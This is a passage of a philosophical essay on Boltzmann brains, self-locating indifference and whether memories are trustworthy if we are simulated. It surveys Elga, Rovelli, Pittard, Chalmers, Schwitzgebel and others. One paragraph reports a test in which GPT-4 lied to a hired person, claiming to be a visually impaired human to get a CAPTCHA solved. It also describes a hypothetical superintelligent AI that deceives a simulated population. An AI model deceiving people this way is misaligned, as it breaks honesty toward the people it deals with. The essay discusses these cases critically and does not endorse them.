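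- Suppose Labelscramble makes people see a hundred random characters, whereas a mislabelled bottle carries the name of a real drug. A readable label is then strong evidence that you *didn't* take Labelscramble.

None of these conclusions undermines itself. Evidence can show both that your eyes are unreliable and that they happen to be right this time, as long as you would have been unlikely to see that evidence if they were wrong.

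Elga then applies the same method to cosmology. You can believe both that the universe is full of Boltzmann brains and that you are an ordinary human only if you reject self-locating indifference. If you accept it, the main options left are that you are a human in a universe without such brains or that you are a Boltzmann brain. Your orderly experience is like the readable label, because a Boltzmann brain could have any jumble of experiences, so an orderly one is much less probable for it than for a human. You should probably conclude that the universe contains no Boltzmann brains and that the cosmological evidence is misleading. If that evidence were overwhelmingly strong, you might instead suspect a conspiracy, madness or a vat, without settling on any of them.

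This does remove the apparent paradox. But in the pill case, you knew about drugs and labels before you looked at the bottle. Everything you know about fluctuations came to you through the memories that are now in doubt, so only your prior probabilities can replace that background knowledge. Elga shows that a person with suitable priors has a stable view, but not which priors are suitable.

### Records and rising entropy

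Rovelli and Wolpert find a fault earlier in the argument, in how we came to know the laws of physics. A law relates the state of the world at one time to its state at another, so you can't discover a law from data about a single moment. You also need to know what the world was like earlier, and for that you rely on records and memories.

Records are reliable only if entropy has been rising. You can infer from a footprint that someone walked on the beach because you assume the sand was smooth beforehand. The foot pushed the sand aside, the energy of the step turned into heat, and the print stayed. If entropy had been falling, heat in the sand could have gathered and shaped a print without a foot. Similarly, a memory device can copy something only if it starts in a known state, such as blank, and erasing it raises the entropy of its surroundings. In separate work, Rovelli shows that lasting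 traces will form if systems are separate, have different temperatures and take a long time to reach equilibrium, conditions that are common in our universe.

Anyone who argues from the laws to Boltzmann brains therefore has two choices:

1. She can trust the records. Then entropy has been rising up to now, and she is not a Boltzmann brain, because entropy falls while such a brain is forming.
2. She can distrust the records. Then she has no evidence for the laws, and without the laws she has no argument that she is probably a Boltzmann brain.

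The standard argument uses the records to establish the laws and then discards the records. Rovelli and Wolpert compare this to a murder trial in which the jury sees only the first of two videos. It shows Bob in the victim's house, and his fingerprints are on the gun. The second shows a robber taking the gun from Bob's coat and firing it. The first video is genuine, but without the second the jury will convict Bob.

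One might object that the laws could be true whether or not we have evidence for them. Rovelli and Wolpert reply that how probable something is for you depends on what you have reason to rely on, and you rely on the laws only because you rely on the records. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, aren't satisfied with this reply. They say that knowing the laws shouldn't hurt, even if you knew them by divine inspiration. But if you then treated every possible state of the world as equally probable, you would still be unable to trust your memory, and your reasoning wouldn't be circular.

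This seems right, and it suggests that the assumption of equal probability is the source of the problem. Nobody learned from laboratory records that all histories that fit the laws and the present data are equally probable. A sceptic can reply that she assumed the laws only to show that they conflict with trust in memory. But they conflict only if we also assume equal probability, and that assumption is easier to give up than either the laws or trust in memory.

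Rovelli and Wolpert show that the standard reason for thinking you are a Boltzmann brain contradicts itself. They concede that this doesn't show you aren't one, and that some variants of the hypothesis avoid the contradiction. They also admit that their own picture is circular, because we trust the second law on the basis of records that are reliable only if the second law holds. They accept the picture because it is coherent and makes successful predictions. In a later paper with Jordan Scharnhorst, *Disentangling Boltzmann Brains, the Time-Asymmetry of Memory, and the Second Law* (2025), they point out that the argument for Boltzmann brains and the argument for the second law each work out the history of entropy from a single chosen moment. The first starts from the present, and the second from a low-entropy beginning. They call the two choices "equally legitimate (or not)", so physics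 alone doesn't tell you which moment to pick.

### How probable your memories are for a Boltzmann brain

A more direct approach is to ask how strongly your experience favours one hypothesis over the other. Dogramaci and Schoenfield (2024), in *Why I Am Not A Boltzmann Brain*, do this with a standard formula. Let *BB* be the hypothesis that you are a Boltzmann brain, *OO* the hypothesis that you are an ordinary observer, and *E* all your evidence. Then

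P(*BB* given *E*) / P(*OO* given *E*) = [P(*BB*) / P(*OO*)] × [P(*E* given *BB*) / P(*E* given *OO*)]

The left side gives the odds after you take your evidence into account, and the right side gives the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If the prior odds that you are a Boltzmann brain are 1 to 100, then for the odds to become even, your evidence would have to be 100 times as probable if you are a Boltzmann brain as if you are an ordinary observer. Even for the odds to reach 1 to 10, it would have to be ten times as probable.

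They argue that your evidence makes it less probable that you are a Boltzmann brain, for much the same reason that coherent memories count against recent creation in general. An ordinary observer's experiences have to be fairly coherent, because she reliably perceives a real environment. A Boltzmann brain could have all the experiences that she could, along with countless incoherent ones, and there is no reason to think that chance is more likely to produce the coherent ones.

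Tailoring the hypothesis to your exact memories doesn't help the sceptic here either. Dogramaci and Schoenfield get the same result if evidence consists of facts about your surroundings, such as that there is an apple in front of you. Most Boltzmann brains have only empty space in front of them.

All this can be true even if your evidence strongly supports a cosmology full of Boltzmann brains. The evidence can make such a universe more probable, and such a universe can make it more probable that you are a Boltzmann brain, without the evidence making it more probable that you are one. For example, learning that a roulette ball landed on 1 or 2 makes it more probable that it landed on 2 or 3, and learning only that it landed on 2 or 3 makes it more probable that it landed on 3 or 4. But if the ball landed on 1 or 2, it can't have landed on 3 or 4.

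Dogramaci and Schoenfield assume that you started out confident that you are an ordinary observer. They acknowledge that they are treating the traditional sceptical problem as solved and asking only whether cosmology revives it. The argument from coherence depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose a universe contains 1,000 ordinary observers and 10³⁰ Boltzmann brains, and that only one Boltzmann brain in 10²⁰ has coherent experience. There are still ten million coherent Boltzmann brains for every ordinary observer. If your prior odds match the numbers of observers, you should be nearly certain that you are a Boltzmann brain, despite your coherent memories. If you instead start with odds of 1 to 100 that you are a Boltzmann brain, the same memories lower them to 1 to 10²². The argument from coherence therefore can't defeat the argument from numbers unless you have some reason not to base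 your prior odds on the numbers of observers.

### The dispute over indifference

Self-locating indifference, which philosophers in this debate call Center Indifference, is the principle that your confidence that you are a certain kind of observer should match the proportion of observers who are of that kind, at least among those who share your evidence. Dogramaci and Schoenfield try to show that this principle has absurd results. Here, the majority hypothesis is the claim that nearly all brains with your evidence are Boltzmann brains.

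1. If indifference is correct, you are more likely to be a Boltzmann brain if the majority hypothesis is true than if it is false.
2. It follows that the majority hypothesis is more probable if you are a Boltzmann brain with your evidence than if you are an ordinary observer with the same evidence.
3. But if you are a Boltzmann brain, your evidence is random and tells you nothing, so the majority hypothesis remains improbable.
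4. So the majority hypothesis is also improbable if you are an ordinary observer, whatever your evidence is.

This would mean that an astronomer could examine an enormous sample of brains that have the same evidence she has, find that they were all Boltzmann brains, and still not be entitled to believe that most such brains are. This would be so even on the supposition that she is an ordinary observer with good eyesight. Dogramaci and Schoenfield think we should reject indifference instead. We can then accept whatever cosmologists discover and remain confident that we are not Boltzmann brains.

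In *Advancing the Boltzmann Brain Skeptical Challenge*, Pittard accepts that steps 1 and 2 follow from indifference but denies step 3. The majority hypothesis is about only the brains with your evidence, so the content of that evidence can matter even if it is random. Suppose you seem to remember tossing 100 fair coins and getting 100 tails. An ordinary observer who tosses 100 coins has about one chance in 10³⁰ of getting that result. A Boltzmann brain that seems to remember tossing 100 coins is as likely to remember 100 tails as 50. So even if only a tenth of the brains with coherent experience are Boltzmann brains, they make up nearly all the brains with this apparent memory.

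Something similar happens with evidence that would support the majority hypothesis. Pittard imagines a machine that counts the Boltzmann brains in a random sample of 1,000 brains with coherent experience. If ordinary observers outnumber Boltzmann brains by a thousand to one, an ordinary observer has less than one chance in 10³⁰⁰⁰ of seeing the machine display "1,000". For a Boltzmann brain that seems to see the display, the chance is one in 1,001. So almost every brain that sees that number would be a Boltzmann brain, even though such brains would be rare. If you saw it and were a Boltzmann brain, the majority hypothesis would probably be true, and step 3 fails.

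Pittard also shows that a parallel argument would refute ordinary rules for drawing random samples, which nobody doubts. His reply seems to succeed, so opponents of indifference need a different objection. The reply doesn't prove that indifference is correct, and Pittard says real doubts about it remain.

If you reject indifference, the coherence of your memories is evidence that you aren't a Boltzmann brain, but it is no reason to doubt a theory that predicts many such brains. If you accept indifference, you can't both believe such a theory and trust your memories, so your confidence in your memories becomes a reason to doubt the theory.

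### Could the scientific evidence itself be an illusion?

Pittard thinks that most philosophers in this debate have worried about the wrong thing. He agrees that you shouldn't believe you are a Boltzmann brain. But suppose you seem to remember reading, in many reliable places, that cosmologists have overwhelming evidence for a universe full of such brains with experiences like yours. There are three possibilities:

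- The universe really is full of them.
- Cosmologists do say this, but it is false.
- It is false and cosmologists have reached no such consensus, so your apparent memories of what they say are misleading.

If indifference is correct, you can't rationally believe the first, because you would then have to think you are probably a Boltzmann brain and distrust the evidence. You can keep trusting your memory only if you accept the second. But Pittard argues that if the evidence seemed as strong as the evidence that there are many galaxies, it might be more reasonable to suspect that you are dreaming or being deceived than to think that all of cosmology is so badly wrong.

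He supports this with another story about coins. He collects 100 coins during the day from shops, sofas and fountains, takes them alone into the woods and tosses each one once. Every coin lands tails. He seems more likely to be dreaming or hallucinating than to have got this result by luck. A person can start out very confident that she isn't dreaming and still be right to change her mind if her experience becomes strange enough.

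Coherent memories don't help against this worry as they do against chance, because a deceiver could give them to you and a very realistic dream might contain them. Pittard's sceptic doesn't have to say which of these has happened. Elga likewise allows that you might become confident that something is wrong without knowing what.

Pittard concedes that the present evidence for Boltzmann brains is too weak to create much pressure of this kind. It is hard to see how it could become as strong as the evidence for galaxies. Astronomers can photograph galaxies, but nobody can observe whether empty space will keep the same energy for *e*^(10⁶⁶) years. A theory could fit everything we can see and still be wrong about the very distant future, and such an error would not be a great embarrassment for cosmologists. You could also accept the physics and reject phenomenal internalism, as Saad does when he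 denies that Boltzmann brains are conscious. Pittard finds that implausible, but it would let you agree with cosmologists about what matter the universe contains and disagree only about which of it has experiences.

### The choice of prior

Ebtekar and colleagues think that the problem of Boltzmann brains has little to do with cosmology. In a paper mainly about how machines learn, they argue that it would arise even in a universe without such brains, for anyone who started with no expectation that the world is orderly.

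They illustrate this with a rule that turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. You learn that it turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. About 288 quintillion rules (19¹⁶) fit these examples, and exactly as many of them turn 0 into 7 as turn it into 0, which is what most people will guess. If you began by treating every rule as equally probable, you have learned nothing about 0, and more examples of other numbers won't help.

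The same thing happens if you begin by treating every possible state of the universe as equally probable. Nearly all of those states are disordered, so whatever you have observed, you should expect disorder everywhere else. Knowing the laws of physics doesn't help. Ebtekar and colleagues suppose that you also start with a gigabyte of memory whose contents you know for certain. Even if you then make measurements, the second law prevents your picture of the universe from ever containing more than a gigabyte's worth of order. In physical units that is less than 10⁻¹³ joules per kelvin, which is far too little for you to conclude that there is a planet under your feet, so you would reason as if you were a Boltzmann brain whether or not you were one.

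Their solution is a prior that gives more weight to possibilities that a short computer program can generate. An orderly world whose laws produced your memories and will go on producing similar experiences has a shorter description than a list of unconnected accidents. They cite work by Marcus Hutter, one of the paper's authors, and by Markus Müller to argue that someone with this prior will make ordinary predictions even if she knows that her universe is full of Boltzmann brains. So, unlike Carroll, they see no reason to reject a cosmological theory for predicting Boltzmann brains.

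This is a good diagnosis, because it explains why the argument from time-symmetric laws goes wrong even if you are entitled to use the laws. It is less clear that the solution justifies trusting your memory. The length of a description depends on the language you use, and one could invent a language in which a lone brain in empty space has the shortest description. Ebtekar and colleagues admit that there is no absolute standard of simplicity. They favour whatever has a short description relative to the information and means of computing we already have, but a sceptic about memory will ask how we know what information and means those are.

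A physicalist can't accept Müller's own reason for preferring this kind of prediction, which he debates with the philosopher Kelvin McQueen in *Realism about the external world* (2026). Müller defends a form of idealism on which you are a pattern of information and not any particular piece of matter. The same pattern occurs in ordinary brains and in Boltzmann brains, so he thinks it makes no sense to ask which of them you are, only what you will experience next. He argues that the number of Boltzmann brains is irrelevant, and that "business as usual" is much more probable than a sudden blaze of radiation as you fall apart, because it continues your present state in a simpler way.

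McQueen objects that Müller isn't entitled to describe a Boltzmann brain as having an ordinary past and then disintegrating. Müller's comparison depends on that description, but a newly formed brain has only the appearance of an ordinary past. A physicalist can also object that if your experience depends on a particular brain, there is a fact about how that brain formed, even if you can't discover it. She can still adopt Müller's rule of predicting by simplicity instead of by counting observers, but she needs some other reason for it.

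### How much you remember at one moment

Dogramaci and Schoenfield's argument is persuasive largely because you seem to have so much coherent experience. Their example of *E* begins with an apple falling from a tree and slowly rotting, and goes on to include everything that led you to believe the laws of physics. But the objection to Brandt's appeal to agreement among memories applies here too, because you never have all of this in mind at once. At any moment you are aware of a few memories and have a general sense that the rest would fit together if you went through them.

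Chance could produce that sense without the memories. Carroll explains that the most probable fluctuation with a given feature is the smallest one that has it. A brain that is merely convinced it remembers a whole childhood needs less order than one that stores thousands of matching episodes. If your evidence is only what you are experiencing now, it contains much less order than your life seems to, so the likelihood ratio against a Boltzmann brain is much less extreme. The ratio should still favour an ordinary past, because most random arrangements wouldn't produce even one sensible thought.

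A physicalist might also count the traces stored in her brain as evidence, since they are physically there even when she isn't thinking about them. But she can check whether they are coherent only by recalling them one after another, which takes time. If she spends a minute going through her memories of school and they keep fitting together, this counts heavily against her being a Boltzmann brain, because we would expect a random brain to become confused almost at once. By the end of the minute, though, she has only her memory of how it began, and that memory could also have formed by chance.

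## Memories in a simulation built by someone

If a brain formed by chance went through its memories, it would probably become confused within a minute. A simulated person might never become confused, because whoever built her simulation may want her memories to make sense and may correct them when they don't. The coherence of your memories is therefore no evidence against skilled designers, as with the creators of Rinard's one-minute brain.

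If simulation realism is right, your memories are mostly true in a simulation that has run for your whole life and includes the people and places you remember. A simulation that leaves much of this out could make many of them false. Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Let's hope we're not living in a simulation*, calls a simulation catastrophically small if it would make a substantial share of our everyday beliefs false. It might contain only one city, have started ten years ago, or be populated mostly by people who feel nothing. In his most extreme example, the simulation contains only you and what you can immediately perceive, began five minutes ago and will end in another five.

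Schwitzgebel thinks that if you take the simulation hypothesis seriously at all, you should assign a substantial part of your credence in it to small simulations. He suggests 10%, 50% and 90% as possible figures without choosing among them. If we have no idea what simulators want or what resources they have, we shouldn't be confident that they would build a large world. He also rejects the reply that we can assume without support that billions of people exist, because learning that you were simulated should make you reconsider that assumption.

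### How would anyone make the memories?

Chalmers replies that even false memories have to be generated somehow. You may have thousands of detailed memories of your sister, and to produce them, simulators would need to know how she talks, what makes her laugh and how she reacts when you are late. The obvious method is to simulate her and let the two of you interact, but then the conversations you remember really took place. If the simulators do the same for everyone and everywhere you remember, they will have run a large simulation rather than a small one.

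Chalmers's main example is a video call. Suppose that only New York is simulated, and that Chalmers, who is there, remembers a long conversation yesterday with Schwitzgebel in California. Chalmers's half of the call really happened, and something had to produce the other half, including answers to questions he thought of on the spot. He would easily have noticed a crude imitation, so he thinks the simulators would need something close to a full simulation of Schwitzgebel. They would need the same for most people with whom any New Yorker has had a long conversation. Those people would mention friends, some of whom would appear on video, and the simulators would soon be simulating billions of people. Chalmers allows that a fairly isolated population in an earlier period would be easier to simulate.

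Schwitzgebel was responding to an earlier version of this argument in *Reality+*, where Chalmers says the simplest way to get consistent memories and fossils is to choose some laws of nature and let history unfold. Schwitzgebel answers that simple laws are only one kind of simplicity, and that a city is simpler than a planet in another way because it contains far fewer people and objects. Chalmers grants that simulators who cared mainly about us might fake everything outside the solar system with patterns of light. By the same reasoning, simulators who cared about one city might put a false screen at its edge, invent the news from elsewhere and give returning travellers memories of their trips. If they cared only about people as they are now, they might invent plausible records, because that could take less computation than simulating billions of years of Earth's history.

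The result wouldn't have to be perfect, because the simulators could repair any inconsistencies people noticed and rewrite those people's memories. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, had already suggested that a simulation's director could edit the brains of people who spotted an anomaly, or go back a few seconds and run the simulation again. The occupants of a brief simulation would also have little time to check anything. Schwitzgebel imagines a few dozen people in a room listening to a philosophy talk. One or two might check the sports news on their phones, but simulators could probably fake that for several minutes.

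People can also be poor at checking. The *Online Appendices for Reality+* describe experiments on choice blindness, in which people choose the more attractive of two faces and the experimenters then act as if they had chosen the other one. People often don't notice, and go on to explain why they chose the face they had actually rejected.

Chalmers is probably right about calls taking place now, because you can ask the person on the screen anything you like. His argument is weaker for calls you only remember. A day after an hour's conversation, you may recall a few remarks and a general impression. Writing those into your memory would take much less work than simulating the conversation, and simulators could wait until you tried to recall more before they added anything. They could therefore give you the memories without simulating everything the memories seem to record.

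Copying is another way round the argument. Schwitzgebel mentions, in a different context, that simulators might copy a world or return to a saved point. They could then run one large simulation in full, save it, and start a million brief simulations from the saved state, each containing a single room. They would need to produce the detailed memories only once. This possibility threatens your beliefs about the present more than your beliefs about the past. If you were in one of the copies, the video call you remember would have taken place in the original and caused your memory through the copying. You would be wrong to think that your friend was now in California, and perhaps wrong to think that it was you who spoke to him, but right about much of what was said.

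### Stand-ins, edited minds and very small simulations

Simulators could save work by using something like a language model for everyone outside the city. Schwitzgebel helped make a language model that imitates the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and some people couldn't tell its answers from Dennett's. Chalmers points out that this test used only short texts in special contexts, though he accepts that someone might eventually build a version that also copied Dennett's voice and appearance. He replies that a model this good would itself be a high-grade simulation of a person, so the simulators would still have to do a lot of simulating.

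That is a fair point about the amount of work, but if the stand-in felt nothing, your memory of your friend enjoying his own joke would be false. Chalmers accepts that stand-ins would cast more doubt on other minds than on the physical world. The philosopher Grace Helton, to whom Chalmers replies in a separate paper, says simulators might prefer stand-ins because a world with one conscious person contains much less suffering than a world with billions. Bostrom, who calls such stand-ins "shadow-people", doubts that we know how much less computation they would need, or whether anything could behave exactly like a human being and have no experience.

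The simulators could also control your mind directly. If a stand-in gave a wooden answer, they could make you hear it as witty, or remove your memory of it. Bostrom considers simulators who skip parts of people's lives and give them false memories of the kind of experiences they would have had. He notes that this offers a far-fetched solution to the problem of evil. On this solution, which you could entertain only when you weren't in pain, nobody has ever suffered and all memories of suffering are illusions.

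Chalmers concedes that mind control would make smaller simulations possible, but treats it as a separate sceptical problem. Someone could tamper with an unsimulated brain too, and Descartes worried about a demon who interferes with our arithmetic. The distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't make edited memories less likely, and a simulated person who wonders whether to trust her memory needs to know how often simulators edit memories. Chalmers also says that code may be easier to manipulate than brains, which suggests that the risk of edited memories is greater in a pure simulation than in a vat.

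Very small simulations avoid the problem because their occupants have hardly any memories. You might be waking from a nap in a dark room, with only a vague sense that you have a life and there is a world outside. The simulation might end as soon as you started to go through your memories or picked up the phone. Chalmers admits that we perhaps can't rule this out at such moments. But the method wouldn't work for even one ordinary day of reading, remembering and talking to people, and he finds it hard to see a natural stopping point between these tiny simulations and a simulation of the whole Earth.

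### Counting the people in large and small simulations

Most simulated people might live in large simulations even if small ones are much more common. Schwitzgebel imagines a society that runs a million simulations of one person alone in a room and a single simulation of a planet with a billion people. If you know only that you are one of these simulated people, self-locating indifference implies that you are a thousand times more likely to be on the planet than alone in a room.

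In general, if there are *r* small simulations for every large one, with *s* people in each small simulation and *L* in each large one, then

odds of being in a large simulation = *L* / (*r* × *s*)

The odds are even when *r* = *L*/*s*. The table is for *L* = 1 billion, assuming 50 people at the philosophy talk and 10 million in the city.

| Small simulation | People in each | Small simulations per large one at which the odds are even |
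|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 1 | 1 billion |
| A philosophy talk | 50 | 20 million |
| One city | 10 million | 100 |

Bostrom estimates that there would have to be about 100 billion single-life simulations for each of his large simulations before most simulated people were in single-life ones, because each large simulation includes everyone who has ever lived. Chalmers uses the same arithmetic against Helton. You know that you are conscious, so in a simulation with one conscious person and 999,999,999 stand-ins, you could only be the conscious person, and the simulation counts only once.

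The argument from numbers is strong against simulations of one person but weak against simulations of a city. If simulators built just 101 cities for every planet, most simulated people would live in cities with nothing outside them. To rule out such cities, Chalmers has to rely on his argument about how simulators would make the memories, so the case of the video call matters more than the numbers.

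Schwitzgebel accepts the reasoning about numbers but thinks the resources simulations require may outweigh it. Today we run many small simulations for games and research, and our planet-sized models, such as those of the climate, treat people only as aggregates. Chalmers answers that he has already allowed for this by supposing that small simulations are far more common. Bostrom's estimates give Chalmers some support. Bostrom thinks most of the computing would go into simulating brains, so simulating one person would take about a billionth as much computing power as simulating a billion people for the same length of time, which is the same amount per person. For the odds to be even, simulators would have to use as much computing power on lone individuals as on whole planets.

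Brief simulations take less computation per person. In his calculation, Bostrom allows 50 years for a human life, or about 1.5 billion seconds. With the computation needed for one such life, simulators could run five million people for five minutes each. The people in brief simulations would then outnumber those living long lives by five million to one, but the total minutes of experience would be the same for both groups. Counting minutes seems more sensible if you are asking whether *this* moment belongs to a long life or a short one, but self-locating indifference, as usually stated, doesn't specify whether to count people or minutes.

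Problems like these have made some philosophers doubt the principle itself. In *Against Self-Location*, Adlam (2024) argues that no way of assigning purely self-locating credences is rationally compelling. She draws partly on Bertrand's paradox, in which treating all possibilities as equally likely gives different answers depending on how you divide them up. Bostrom thinks his own principle avoids the paradox because it covers only the question of which observer you are. But even that question raises the choice between counting people and counting minutes.

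Bostrom also argues that if everyone bet on belonging to the majority, almost everyone would win. Adlam holds that, in practice, self-locating credences only express our goals. On her view, Bostrom's bet is a good one if you want as many people as possible to win, but you don't have to have that goal.

Even if you accept indifference and count people, you can't ignore your uncertainty about *r*. Suppose you are 90% confident that there are a million one-person simulations for every large one, and 10% confident that there are a trillion. In the first case, about one simulated person in a thousand is alone, and in the second, about 999 in a thousand are. If you are simulated, your credence that you are alone should then be about 10%, almost entirely because of the less likely case. To get a much lower figure, you would have to be very sure how simulators behave. Chalmers is not that sure, and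 he allows small simulations a probability of at least one in ten, given that we are simulated.

### Simulators who want to deceive us

The simulators discussed so far planted false memories only to save money. Susan Schneider's *Illusory world skepticism* considers one who wants to deceive. A superintelligent AI called Pandora builds a world as unlike her own as possible. She gives it invented laws of nature, a false history and a made-up religion, and fills its internet with AI systems that spread misinformation. Schneider accepts that the things in this world are real, but she still calls the world illusory because its designer deliberately distorts its inhabitants' beliefs on a large scale.

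Schneider doesn't think we probably live in such a world, but she thinks the possibility is serious if the simulation argument is sound. Other civilisations could be billions of years older than ours, and she expects the most advanced to consist of superintelligent AIs, which would be the most likely builders of a simulated world. AI systems can also be deceptive. She cites a test in which GPT-4 hired a person to solve a puzzle meant to keep out machines, and told that person it was a human with poor eyesight. She says that if we are simulated, the probability that our world is illusory may be below 10%.

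Chalmers replies that a simulator who wants to deceive people may fail. The machines in *The Matrix* may have meant to make people believe falsely that there were tables, but if simulation realism is true, the people were right about the tables and the machines made a philosophical mistake. Pandora's "fake" laws are the real laws of the world her people live in, and her people would be wrong only if they thought that the same laws held outside it. He agrees that she could deceive them about many particular matters, just as people deceive one another in an ordinary world, but he sees no clear way for her to deceive them about everything. He also hopes that an AI able to simulate a universe would have overcome the faults of present systems, though he admits that our own world contains plenty of bias and misinformation.

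This reply is good for beliefs about tables and laws, but poor for beliefs about history. If Pandora's people believe in a war that never took place, inside their world or outside it, they are wrong. Simulation realism is a view about what a battle would consist of, and it doesn't establish whether one took place. Chalmers could say that Pandora would have to simulate the war to get its records right, but a superintelligent designer might be able to forge them. A false history could also make most of people's beliefs about the past false without coming close to deceiving them about everything.

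### Is there any reason to trust the traces?

Godfrey-Smith thinks suspecting you are in a simulation means suspecting that all your memory traces are "cooked up". He compares our possible simulators to the aliens in the film *Dark City*, who repeatedly rearrange the memories of a city's inhabitants as part of something like an experiment. He thinks simulators are as likely to be of this kind as any other. You would also have no basis for guessing what they want, since your ideas about motives come from the same doubtful memories.

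Godfrey-Smith concludes that the simulation hypothesis has at least as serious a problem as the Boltzmann-brain hypothesis. If believing that you are a Boltzmann brain undermines your evidence for that belief, as Carroll says, then believing that you are simulated undermines your evidence for that too. Godfrey-Smith doesn't think this rules out either hypothesis. He thinks that once you have a new reason to doubt your memory, you can't restore your earlier confidence by pointing out that the reason is now doubtful too.

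Counting observers also supports the two hypotheses in similar ways. In *Simulation Expectation*, Thomas (2024) gives a new argument that we are much more likely to be simulated than not, and notes that similar arguments would imply that we are more likely to be Boltzmann brains than ordinary people.

Chalmers denies that they are on a par, because if simulation realism is true, you can suspect that you are simulated without doubting your memory or your science. He thinks many everyday beliefs would survive even in a simulation of only part of the world. In his rejoinder, Godfrey-Smith agrees that you *can* go on trusting your memory, but asks what reason you would have to trust it if you think hidden agents with unknown motives control it.

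Chalmers is right that a Boltzmann brain's apparent memories come from chance by definition, whereas a simulated person's may come from the events she remembers. But simulation realism doesn't answer Godfrey-Smith's question. On Chalmers's view, a table is equally real whether its simulation has run for billions of years or began this morning, though you could have bought it last year only in the older simulation. His arguments for expecting a long-running simulation concern how simulators would make memories and how many people live in large simulations, and they don't depend on simulation realism.

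Godfrey-Smith gives no reason to think that simulators who can alter memories usually do so. A bank could alter the record of your savings, but that alone is no reason to think it has. Unlike a bank customer with receipts, a simulated person has no records beyond her simulators' reach, so she can't confirm that they are honest, but she has no evidence of tampering either. In saying that one kind of simulator is as likely as another, Godfrey-Smith divides his credence equally among theories about motives, which is much harder to defend than dividing it equally among observers. There is also some reason to expect accurate memories, because people in a simulation that runs without interference form memories of what happens without any extra work by the simulators, while planting false ones takes effort.

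Your memories can help you a little here. Suppose that, if you are simulated, you begin by giving equal credence to three kinds of simulator:

- Thorough simulators run the whole history. The probability that your memories are coherent is 90%.
- Careless simulators plant memories and don't check them. The probability is 1%.
- Careful deceivers plant memories and correct any mistakes. The probability is 90%.

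When you find that your memories are coherent, your credence in careless simulators falls from 33% to about 0.6%, while your credences in thorough simulators and in simulators who carefully hide what they have done rise to nearly 50% each. Coherent memories are good evidence against carelessness, but they don't help you decide between the other two hypotheses. For that you would need to know about the simulators' motives. In a reply that Schwitzgebel (2011) published as *Bostrom's Response to My Discussion of the Simulation Argument*, Bostrom says that we should be diffident about working out such motives, but not necessarily despair of it.

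The amount of doubt also depends on how likely you think it is that you are simulated. Chalmers gives the simulation hypothesis at least 25%, and small simulations at least a tenth of that, so he should have a credence of at least 2.5% that much of what he takes for granted about the world is false. Schwitzgebel is far more inclined to think a simulation would be small, but he gives the hypothesis at most 1%, so even if he put 90% of that on small simulations, his credence would be at most 0.9%. Godfrey-Smith thinks that if you suspected you were in a simulation, you would lose your trust in memory, but he gives the hypothesis so little credence that he can go on trusting his own.
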